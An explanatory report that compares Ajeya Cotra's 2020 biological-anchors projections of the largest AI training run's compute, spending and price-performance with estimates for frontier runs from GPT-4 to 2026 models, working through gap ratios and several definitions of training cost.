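# Projected and actual compute of the largest AI training runs: how much of the gap is spending and how much is price-performance

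## What did the 2020 biological anchors report project for the largest training run?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, is a 2020 draft report on when artificial intelligence might transform the world economy ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote it. Most of the report is about how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. A shorter part forecasts how much computation a developer could afford for a single training run in a given year, based on how much the developer would spend on the run and how much computation each dollar would buy.

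A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Where the figure is known, this includes post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable product. The largest run at a given date is the run with the most training compute completed by then, whether or not the developer has released the model. The notation 1.5e17 means 1.5 × 10^17.

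### Why the report needed a forecast of affordable compute

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether this could plausibly happen within ten to twenty years. The answer affected how much money it would put into AI risk and how specific its bets could be, since over a short horizon a funder can guess which institutions and model designs will matter.

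Cotra told Filan that people who extrapolate from AI's past achievements disagree about what to measure. Some measure the share of jobs that machines have automated and conclude that the endpoint is a thousand years away. Others point out that machines can already see, hear and handle language, and conclude that it is a few years away. Compute has a unit of measurement, so Cotra instead asked the narrower question of when the compute to train a single transformative model would become affordable.

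The first part of that question is how much computation the training run would require. Cotra estimated this using the "anchors" of the title, which are biological analogies such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or the computation of all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. By her account, the estimates spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. Forecasting a date also requires estimating when a developer could afford the run. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* put the cost of training a brain-sized model on the hardest human tasks at roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra's forecast date is the year when the falling cost of such a run meets the rising amount a developer can pay.

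Three trends bring the two together: cheaper computation, larger budgets and better algorithms. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but they don't add to the number of FLOP performed, so a count of physical compute excludes them. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) nevertheless attributes most of the report's error about dates to algorithmic progress. The projected size of the largest run comes from multiplying the effects of the other two trends.

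Cotra worked much less on the affordability half of the report than on the biological half. For each year, her model uses a single value for prices and another for spending, without probability distributions. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had written most of the text before July 2020. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, notes that her yearly forecasts start in 2025 because she expected training runs to grow very fast until then and more slowly afterwards. For the years before 2025, she made only a few remarks tied to specific dates.

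### Compute as spending times price-performance

The projection rests on an identity:

training compute (FLOP) = spending ($) × price-performance (FLOP per $)

Spending is the dollar cost of the compute for one training run. It leaves out salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments, all of which Cotra treated separately. Price-performance is the number of FLOP actually performed in training for each of those dollars. It has parts of its own:

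price-performance = (peak FLOP/s in the number format used × utilization × 3,600) ÷ price of one chip-hour

A chip's advertised peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits represent each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second. *Epoch AI's Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on a chip's specialised "tensor" circuits runs roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so a reader who doesn't know the format of a quoted peak can misjudge the chip's speed by a factor of ten. Utilization is the share of the peak that goes into useful model computation. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

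The price of a chip-hour is the most troublesome term because there are two defensible ways to set it. Rental cost multiplies the chip-hours in a run by a market price per chip-hour, which includes the cloud company's margin. Amortized cost takes the part of the hardware's purchase price used up during the run and adds energy. For a developer that owns its chips, amortized cost usually gives a lower spending estimate. The run's FLOP count is the same either way, so switching to a method that lowers estimated spending raises estimated price-performance by the same factor.

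Forecast errors can cancel in the same way. A quantity's gap ratio is its observed value divided by its projected value, so a ratio above 1 means the projection was too low. If a run costs half of what Cotra projected and each dollar buys twice the computation she projected, the gap ratio for compute is 1, even though both of her inputs were wrong by a factor of two. The gap ratio for compute is the product of the gap ratios for spending and price-performance, so their logarithms add. Each factor's log share is the logarithm of its gap ratio divided by the logarithm of the gap ratio for compute. The two shares add up to one, though one of them can be negative.

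### The price forecast

Cotra's reference machine was the V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia had been selling for some years by 2020. Her assumptions about it appear most plainly in remarks she made in 2022, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes alongside page-numbered passages from the report itself. Cotra had used a rental price of about $1 an hour and had assumed that training runs achieve about a third of the chip's peak. Nvidia rates the V100 at about 1.25e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit tensor arithmetic, which gives:

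1.25e14 × ⅓ × 3,600 ÷ $1 ≈ 1.5e17 FLOP per dollar

The same chip at the same price would deliver roughly a tenth of that in 32-bit arithmetic, so the forecast's starting point assumes 16-bit training. The report's estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, provides a rough check on the figure. Cotra put its training at about 1.3e23 FLOP and $1 million, or 1.3e17 FLOP per dollar.

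Her model uses 4e17 FLOP per dollar for 2025, and the price of computation then halves every 2.5 years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 essay series that analyzes the hardware side of the model, adds that the improvement levels off by 2100 after six orders of magnitude, half as many as in the preceding sixty years.

The 2.5-year doubling time is a compromise between two historical trends. The price of compute fell relatively slowly from 2008 to 2018, and Cotra thought this recent trend was more informative because it probably reflected diminishing returns in making silicon chips. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change in the underlying hardware. She thought it made no sense to extrapolate a slow decade over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that the A100, Nvidia's successor to the V100, was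 enough of an advance to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years instead of about 3.5.

She also listed where the gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* collects her items into a 144-fold improvement over about twenty years:

- a factor of about 3 from more efficient transistors
- a factor of about 6 from designing chips specifically for deep learning
- a factor of about 2 because chip makers could spread research costs over longer product cycles once progress slowed
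- a factor of about 2 because buyers could keep each chip for longer before it became obsolete
- a factor of about 2 from economies of scale together with further specialization and optimization

A 144-fold gain in twenty years is a doubling about every 2.8 years. The model assumes a doubling every 2.5 years, which would give a 256-fold gain, so the itemised improvements do not quite reach the forecast. For the remainder, Cotra expected improvements to silicon that nobody had yet identified. She also thought it substantially possible that another kind of hardware would take over, with optical computing the nearest candidate.

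The factor of 6 matters most for the years up to 2026. Cotra expected this gain only once, within five to ten years of writing, from two sources. Moving data accounted for 70% to 80% of the cost of a graphics chip, and designs that keep memory closer to the arithmetic circuits could cut total costs by a factor of about 3. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could add a factor of about 2. The report thus includes an explicit forecast for number formats but seems to include none for utilization, which stays at a third.

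She seems to have expected very little of that one-time gain by 2025. The increase from 1.5e17 in 2020 to 4e17 in 2025 is a factor of 2.7, almost exactly what the slow 3.5-year doubling yields over five years with nothing added for specialization, though the match may be a coincidence. Running the model's 2.5-year doubling backwards from 2025 instead gives 1e17 in 2020, a third below the V100 figure, and a fourfold gain over the five years. Even a fourfold gain is too small to include the full factor of 6 by 2025, let alone that factor on top of ordinary progress.

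Cotra had little confidence in any of these projections. She considered the hardware prices "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the report's quantitative estimates, because the semiconductor industry produces detailed cost forecasts and she had neither read them nor interviewed a hardware expert. In 2022 she raised the 2025 value to 3.8e18, more than nine times the original.

### The spending forecast

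Cotra estimated that AlphaStar, which DeepMind had described publicly, cost $1 million to train. She supposed that the largest run behind an unreleased or proprietary model, such as a language model inside a Google product, was already two to eight times bigger and had cost $2 million to $8 million. Based on that guess, she thought it quite likely that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She projected $1 billion for 2025.

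Cotra's forecasts are for when a training run of a given size is first completed. She wrote that there would probably be a "non-trivial delay" before a run of that size was first published, so comparing her forecasts only with released models will tend to make them look too high. The figure of "at least $20 million" for 2020 and 2021 is a lower bound, and a central estimate would be higher.

Cotra gave several reasons for the $1 billion figure. Reaching it from AlphaStar's $1 million would take ten doublings in five years, or one about every six months, which she understood to be the recent pace of growth in spending on the most expensive run. Hadshar traces this understanding to an influential 2018 OpenAI analysis, which had found that the compute used in the largest runs was growing even faster. Cotra also judged that companies such as Google had the money. She thought there was enough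 excitement about deep learning for several companies to pay a few hundred million dollars for a run that produced only promising research and perhaps a modest commercial return. The step from a few hundred million to $1 billion is the least supported part of the argument, and Hadshar reports that Cotra's own conservative value for 2025 was $300 million.

Many forecasters then would have found even the conservative value high. Hadshar's comparison draws on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. Many of them had multiplied costs at the time by a modest factor. Cotra wrote in 2022 that a market downturn had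 made a billion-dollar run by 2025 seem a little less likely to her.

For the period after 2025, she estimated what a company could pay in 2040 if a transformative model seemed within reach, and worked backwards from there rather than extending a trend. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of around ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. She thought a company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, adding $100 billion to $500 billion to its cash. Allowing for growth, a company could put hundreds of billions into a single project by 2040. The whole project, including staff, data and preliminary experiments, would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

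Increasing spending from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in fifteen years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years" on page 42 of the report, and the report's model uses two years. Hadshar's list of inputs gives 2.5 years, but her account of Cotra's reasoning a few lines later gives 2, as does Epoch AI's summary. The difference greatly affects forecasts for the middle of the century but barely affects the one for 2026, when projected spending is $1.41 billion with the shorter doubling time and $1.32 billion with the longer one.

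Cotra capped spending on a single run at 1% of the gross domestic product of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. Her precedents were American megaprojects, including the Manhattan Project, which cost a total of about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Her cap is slightly above Apollo's annual rate. It would have been roughly $210 billion for the United States in 2020, and every projected value before 2027 is far below the cap.

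### The projected path from 2020 to 2026

Multiplying the spending and price-performance forecasts gives 4e26 FLOP for the largest run in 2025. In 2026, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 and price-performance by a factor of 1.32, which raises the projection to about 7.5e26 FLOP. Both curves in the model flatten as they approach their ceilings, but the ceilings are far enough away that an exponential is a good enough approximation for one year.

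Spending has stated values for 2020, 2021 and 2025, while price-performance has the V100 reconstruction for 2020 and the model's value for 2025. To fill in the years between, the table below assumes constant growth of 88% a year for spending from 2021 and 22% a year for price-performance from 2020. Spending quadruples between 2020 and 2021, the six-month doubling Cotra described, and then doubles only about every thirteen months until 2025. If the six-month pace had continued after 2021, the billion-dollar run would have come in late 2023.

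The interpolated figures are also uncertain because Cotra's model uses whole years, and "2025" could mean the beginning or end of the year. The table dates the $1 billion to the end of 2025, in line with her remarks about 2020 and 2021. If she meant the beginning, spending at the end of 2023 would be about $430 million instead of $280 million, and her projection for the end of 2025 would already be close to the 7.5e26 that the table lists under 2026. This choice can change a gap ratio by a factor of about two. Extrapolating price-performance backwards at the 2.5-year doubling time matters less. It would lower the 2023 value from 2.7e17 to 2.3e17.

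All amounts are in 2020 dollars. US consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the projected $1 billion is about $1.25 billion in 2025 dollars, and the projected 4e17 FLOP per dollar is about 3.2e17. The projected compute is the same either way, but comparing current-dollar costs with the original figures without adjusting for inflation overstates spending and understates price-performance relative to the projections.

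Most of the projected growth in compute comes from spending. Between 2020 and 2025, compute is projected to rise about 130-fold, with spending contributing a factor of 50 and price-performance a factor of 2.7. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for four fifths of that growth. After 2025, its share falls to 56%.

In the table, (s) marks a value Cotra stated in the report or its model, (r) the value reconstructed from the V100, (i) an interpolated value, and (e) one extrapolated from the 2025 value at the model's growth rates. Each compute figure is the product of the two figures to its left.

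| Year | Spending on the largest completed run (2020 dollars) | Price-performance (FLOP per 2020 dollar) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | at least $20 million (s) | 1.5e17 (r) | 3.0e24 |
| 2021 | at least $80 million (s) | 1.8e17 (i) | 1.5e25 |
| 2022 | $150 million (i) | 2.2e17 (i) | 3.3e25 |
| 2023 | $280 million (i) | 2.7e17 (i) | 7.6e25 |
| 2024 | $530 million (i) | 3.3e17 (i) | 1.7e26 |
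| 2025 | $1 billion (s) | 4.0e17 (s) | 4.0e26 |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion (e) | 5.3e17 (e) | 7.5e26 |

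## How much compute did the largest runs of 2023 to 2026 use, and how far was that from the projection?

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI publish almost no compute figures for their largest models, so checking Cotra's projection requires estimates. Most of those below come from Epoch AI's database of AI models. The largest runs were slightly below the projection in 2022 and 2023 and about twice the projection in 2025, according to these estimates. The estimates are too uncertain for any single run to show whether developers were above or below the projection.

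### Two ways to estimate an undisclosed run

The first method counts operations. A language model is a large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more:

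training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and in those models only the active parameters count.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the database's documentation, recommends the first method when the details are available. The second usually requires guessing the utilization, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs.

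Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient test because Meta published what both methods need. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

For the hardware method, Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, gives the size of the cluster as 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours, or 78 days on a cluster of that size, and a utilization of around 40%. The H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9e14 FLOP/s:

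16,384 × (78 × 86,400) × 9.9e14 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4e25 FLOP

The second result is about 15% higher. Interruptions may explain some of the difference, since chip-hours can accumulate while a run is stalled. The methods give close results when the inputs are public.

The best evidence for the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, is a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded from leaked data that OpenAI had used around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at about 3.1e14 FLOP/s, so running 25,000 of them for 95 days at 30% to 50% utilization gives between 1.9e25 and 3.2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP corresponds to about 33% utilization.

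The estimate is less certain than that range suggests, because the leak itself could be wrong. Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident" (within a factor of 3 either way), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 31), each meant as a 90% interval. It gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that grade implies an interval of 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP, which is too wide to judge Cotra's forecast by.

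When there aren't even leaks to go on, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. This method would overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually good algorithms, because that developer would get higher scores from the same compute.

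Two of Epoch AI's conventions affect the totals. It counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, and it records fine-tuning separately from a model's main training compute. Recording fine-tuning separately made little difference when post-training was around 1% of a run's compute, but it matters more for recent models.

### The record from GPT-4 to Grok 4

Google's Minerva, the largest model released in 2022, used 2.7e24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so GPT-4 raised the record about eightfold. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra followed in December 2023 at 5.0e25 FLOP. Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, and has not reported how many. Rahman says only that Google used more chips than the 16,384 Meta used for Llama.

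The record then stood for fourteen months. The highest value in Epoch AI's table for a model released in 2024 is 3.8e25 FLOP, for both Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. In February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, at an estimated 3.5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies it as the first model in the database above 1e26. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days later, at an estimated 2.1e26, and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, at 5.0e26.

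None of these developers has published a FLOP count. Under Epoch AI's rules, an estimate that depends on assumed hardware and training time is usually accurate to within a factor of 10 at best. Other estimates for xAI vary by about that much. Transformer reported that some observers thought xAI might have completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, but called the claim dubious and noted estimates closer to 1e26. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is between the two.

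### The largest runs of 2026

Epoch AI seems to have no estimate for any 2026 run larger than Grok 4. Its summary of its findings, which links to survey data from July 2026, still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The summary may be somewhat out of date, since it gives a smaller figure for the world's largest data centre than Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard does. But Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that major models should generally enter the database within two weeks of release, so it is more likely that too little is known about the 2026 runs to estimate their compute.

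Outsiders have made rougher estimates. A commentator on an online forum put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 1e27 FLOP, working from the power supply of the companies' data centres. Each company had roughly 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025. Suppose that 300 megawatts of it went to one training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, and either cluster would peak at about 4e20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so at 40% utilization:

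4e20 × 7.9e6 × 0.40 ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

The calculation shows what the companies could have done with their chips, but it isn't evidence that they did it. The result is proportional to the assumed 300 megawatts. It also depends on the assumption of 8-bit arithmetic, since the same chips would deliver about half as many operations at 16 bits.

The commentator also checked the 1e27 FLOP figure against the size of the models. That much compute would suit a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, and the newest server racks have enough memory to run such a model. This supports the figure less than it seems to, because the commentator derived the parameter count from the compute estimate. The commentator thought the real models might have only about 800 billion active parameters, which at the same ratio would need 4.6e26 FLOP, slightly less than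 Grok 4 used.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations. Parekh adds that this is fifty million times the 18 quintillion used for GPT-1 in 2018, which gives 9e26. Both figures are slightly lower than the forum estimate for models released months earlier, but the difference is well within the error of either source.

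If any of these runs did reach 1e27, it came sooner than some specialists expected. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. (Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.)

Larger unreleased runs may exist too, and they would count towards the record as Cotra defined it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, plots an internal OpenAI model alongside the released ones. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's models' error in predicting unseen code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute could be part of the reason, but better algorithms and data also reduce prediction error, so the finding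 can't be converted into a FLOP count.

### Why the record moved in jumps

OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, and tripling the small amount of post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling the much larger amount used for pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance.

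That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, though it could also have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the chips for experiments and perhaps the training data to do so, and that it was under pressure from competitors to release something. Developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, but the final training run took less, and Cotra's path describes final runs.

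The supply of chips also held back the largest runs. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a 1e27 FLOP run would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to take about half its chips away from customers and experiments for three months. In remarks collected in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to use several.

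Epoch AI expected the pause to be short because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of a run, after which further growth would mean larger runs overall. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, and according to the Times figure, GPT-6 Astra used about four times as much. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its stock of chips grew, and then from about March 2026 used the accumulated chips and research in quick succession. gw offers this as the simplest explanation, against which others should be compared, and doesn't claim to have established it.

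### Five times a year

Growth looks steadier over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Frontier models here are those among the largest at their release, so the growth of the single largest run can differ from this figure.

To see what drove the growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends for the largest models since 2018:

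| Component | Growth per year | Share of the growth in compute (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

Multiplied together, the three rates give growth of about 3.6 times a year. That is somewhat less than the 4.2 times a year Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models lack data on at least one component. Utilization also seems to have grown by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the breakdown. For the five largest models at any time, the share of growth due to the number of chips was higher, at nearly half.

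Developers pay for chip-hours, which are the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run. So about three quarters of the growth came from buying more chip-hours, and about a quarter from faster chips. This is not the same as the split between spending and price-performance, since a faster chip may also cost more per hour.

Longer runs can't add to compute growth indefinitely. A developer that trains for too long misses the better chips and algorithms that arrive during the run, and Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, the largest models would reach that limit around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 2.4-fold a year from more and faster chips alone, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

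Since GPT-4, the record has grown more slowly than the 5-times-a-year trend. Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is growth of a little over 3 times a year between their completion dates, and using 1.3e27 FLOP for early 2026 gives almost the same rate. Growth since GPT-4 looks slower mainly because the longer trend starts in 2020 and so includes the large jump from earlier models to GPT-4. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reaches a similar rate of 3.5 times a year by multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in FLOP per dollar.

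All of these rates are faster than Cotra's. Her path, as interpolated between 2021 and 2025, grows by about 2.3 times a year.

### The gap ratio for each run

Cotra forecast when runs would be completed, so a fair comparison uses completion dates. OpenAI has said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release. For the other runs up to Grok 4, the table uses an assumed completion date of two months before release, and for 2026 it uses approximate dates. Assumed dates are marked with an asterisk. Before 2026 the projection rises about 7% a month, so a three-month error in a date changes the ratio between actual and projected compute by about a fifth.

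| Run | Released | Completed | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Projected compute at completion (FLOP) | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | August 2022 | 2.1e25 | 2.5e25 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | October 2023* | 5.0e25 | 6.3e25 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | December 2024* | 2.1e26 | 1.7e26 | 1.2 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | December 2024* | 3.5e26 | 1.7e26 | 2.1 |
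| Grok 4 | July 2025 | May 2025* | 5.0e26 | 2.3e26 | 2.1 |
| Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 (forum estimate) | spring 2026 | March 2026* | 1.3e27 | 4.7e26 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Times figure) | by October 2026 | July 2026* | 9e26 | 5.7e26 | 1.6 |

For the same estimate of GPT-4's compute, the ratio depends heavily on the date used for the projection. The projection had risen to 4.0e25 by GPT-4's release in March 2023, which lowers the ratio from 0.84 to 0.53. Someone who used the table's value for 2023, which is for the end of that year, would get 0.28 and conclude that Cotra had projected more than three times too much compute.

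Even 0.84 may be too generous to the run, since the early part of the path rests on Cotra's lower bounds for spending.

The gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because the record rises in jumps while the projection is smooth. In July 2022, a month before GPT-4 finished training, the largest completed run on Epoch AI's list was Minerva, which used about an eighth of the projected compute. In late 2024, just before Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were ready, the record was about a third of the projection.

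The table assumes that Cotra's 2025 values apply to the end of that year. Moving them to the beginning of the year makes more difference for the later runs. It raises the projection for May 2025 to about 5e26, which lowers Grok 4's ratio from 2.1 to 1.0, and it lowers the ratio for the forum estimate for early 2026 from 2.8 to about 1.5.

Every ratio in the table is between 1/3 and 3. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 for error in its most reliable estimates, and these are not among its most reliable, so Cotra's projection of total compute was right to within the accuracy of the evidence. The rise in the ratios is harder to attribute to estimation error, because the estimates would have to be too low for the early runs or too high for the later ones, by a factor of about 2.5 overall. That is possible, given how little is known about GPT-4, but the faster growth also appears in Epoch AI's trend,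 which draws on many more models.

The projection reaches 7.5e26 FLOP by the end of 2026. If the largest run completed by then used 1.3e27 FLOP, it will be about 1.7 times the projection. A larger unreleased run would raise that ratio.

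## What did those runs cost, and was it more or less than projected?

The largest known runs probably cost between half and three quarters of what Cotra projected for their dates, if cost means the rental price of the chips. Other definitions of cost can give very different answers. For GPT-4 alone, defensible figures range from $40 million to $800 million.

Converting later prices to Cotra's 2020 dollars means dividing by about 1.18 for 2023 dollars, 1.21 for 2024, 1.25 for 2025 and 1.28 for 2026. The 2026 divisor is based on assumed inflation of about 3%.

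### Four prices for GPT-4

The most detailed cost estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. From a database of 796 notable models, they selected the 41 released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. (The paper's first version covered 45 models.) They matched the models with 142 historical hardware prices, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental.

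Their preferred measure is amortized cost. They assume that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, because newer chips offer more computation for the same money. For GPT-4, they put the purchase price of the hardware at $800 million. Spread over the 25,000 A100 chips in the leaked account of the run, that is $32,000 per chip, including its share of the servers and network. Their method treats A100s as available from about August 2020, and GPT-4's training would have begun around May 2022, so each chip had already lost value for 1.75 years:

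$32,000 × 10^(−0.14 × 1.75) ≈ $18,200

The exponent contains their depreciation rate, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A run of 95 days on 25,000 chips takes 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years. Over short periods the depreciation rate is equivalent to losing 0.32 of the value per year, so the hardware cost of the run is:

6,500 × $18,200 × 0.32 ≈ $38 million

Energy adds a few million dollars, which brings the total to about the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues report.

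Cottier and colleagues found that, across their sample, costs based on rental prices were about twice as high as amortized costs. Doubling the amortized figure gives about $80 million for GPT-4, or $1.40 per chip-hour. They used the discounted rental price for a three-year commitment wherever they could, because quotes they requested from cloud companies showed that customers could negotiate well below the list price.

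They consider rental cost an overestimate for most frontier models, since developers usually own their chips or have private agreements. But amortized cost leaves out some expenses, such as the data centre building and its staff, so the difference between the two isn't all profit for the cloud company.

The estimates can be checked against two models whose costs are known independently. The final run of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, cost about $1.2 million if its share of the project's money matched its share of the project's energy. The amortized estimate of $0.8 million was closer to that figure than the rental estimate of $2 million. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million according to its training log, and the rental estimate of $1.5 million was much closer than the amortized estimate of $0.7 million.

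The third meaning of cost is the purchase price of the whole cluster, which was $800 million for GPT-4. Someone had to find that money before training could start. Most of the cluster's value remained afterwards for other work, so the purchase price is a poor measure of what the run itself used up.

The fourth is the full cost of developing the model, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortized hardware cost for all of GPT-4's development was $90 million. In the four models they studied this way, hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, and research staff, including their shares in the company, 29% to 49%. Those hardware percentages would put GPT-4's total at about $140 million to $190 million.

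| Meaning of cost | GPT-4, 2023 dollars | GPT-4, 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | $34 million |
| Rental | about $80 million | about $68 million |
| Full development, with staff | $140–190 million | $120–160 million |
| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | $680 million |

Cotra's forecast started from the rental price of a V100, so it should be compared with the rental cost of recent runs. Hadshar quotes a 2022 remark in which Cotra said that large companies get compute for a half to a third of the price she had used. Her price was therefore close to what an ordinary customer would pay. The cost estimates for recent runs use prices nearer to what a large developer would pay, and would be higher at ordinary customers' prices.

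Rental cost also suits OpenAI because, as Epoch AI notes, the company owned little of the compute it used in 2024 and rented from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft. The amortized estimate for an OpenAI model is therefore closer to the chip owner's cost for the run than to what OpenAI paid.

### When the length of a run counts separately

Training for twice as long on the same cluster uses twice as many chip-hours and doubles the rental cost, so spending measured by rental cost already includes the length of the run. Listing "longer runs" as a third cause of compute growth, beside spending and price-performance, would count run length twice.

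The purchase price of a cluster doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so here the length has to appear as a separate factor:

training compute = cluster price × useful FLOP/s per dollar of hardware × seconds of training

If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for 190 days instead of 95, its compute would have doubled and its rental cost would have risen from $80 million to $160 million, but the cluster would still have cost $800 million.

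The difference matters because reports about AI often give the price of a data centre. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, the 300 megawatts in the forum estimate for Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 would cost about $11 billion to build. Renting the same capacity for three months would cost less than $1 billion. Cotra's projected $1.1 billion for early 2026 measures something different from the building cost, so the tenfold gap between them does not mean that spending was ten times the projection.

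### What the later runs cost

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the rental cost from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the hourly price. It thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The evidence for the number of chips includes satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the geometric midpoints gives:

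63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

If the three inputs are independent, the 80% interval for their product is roughly $200 million to $750 million. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run ended in September 2024, about three months earlier than if it had ended two months before release. The earlier date would raise the gap ratio for the model's compute from 1.2 to about 1.5.

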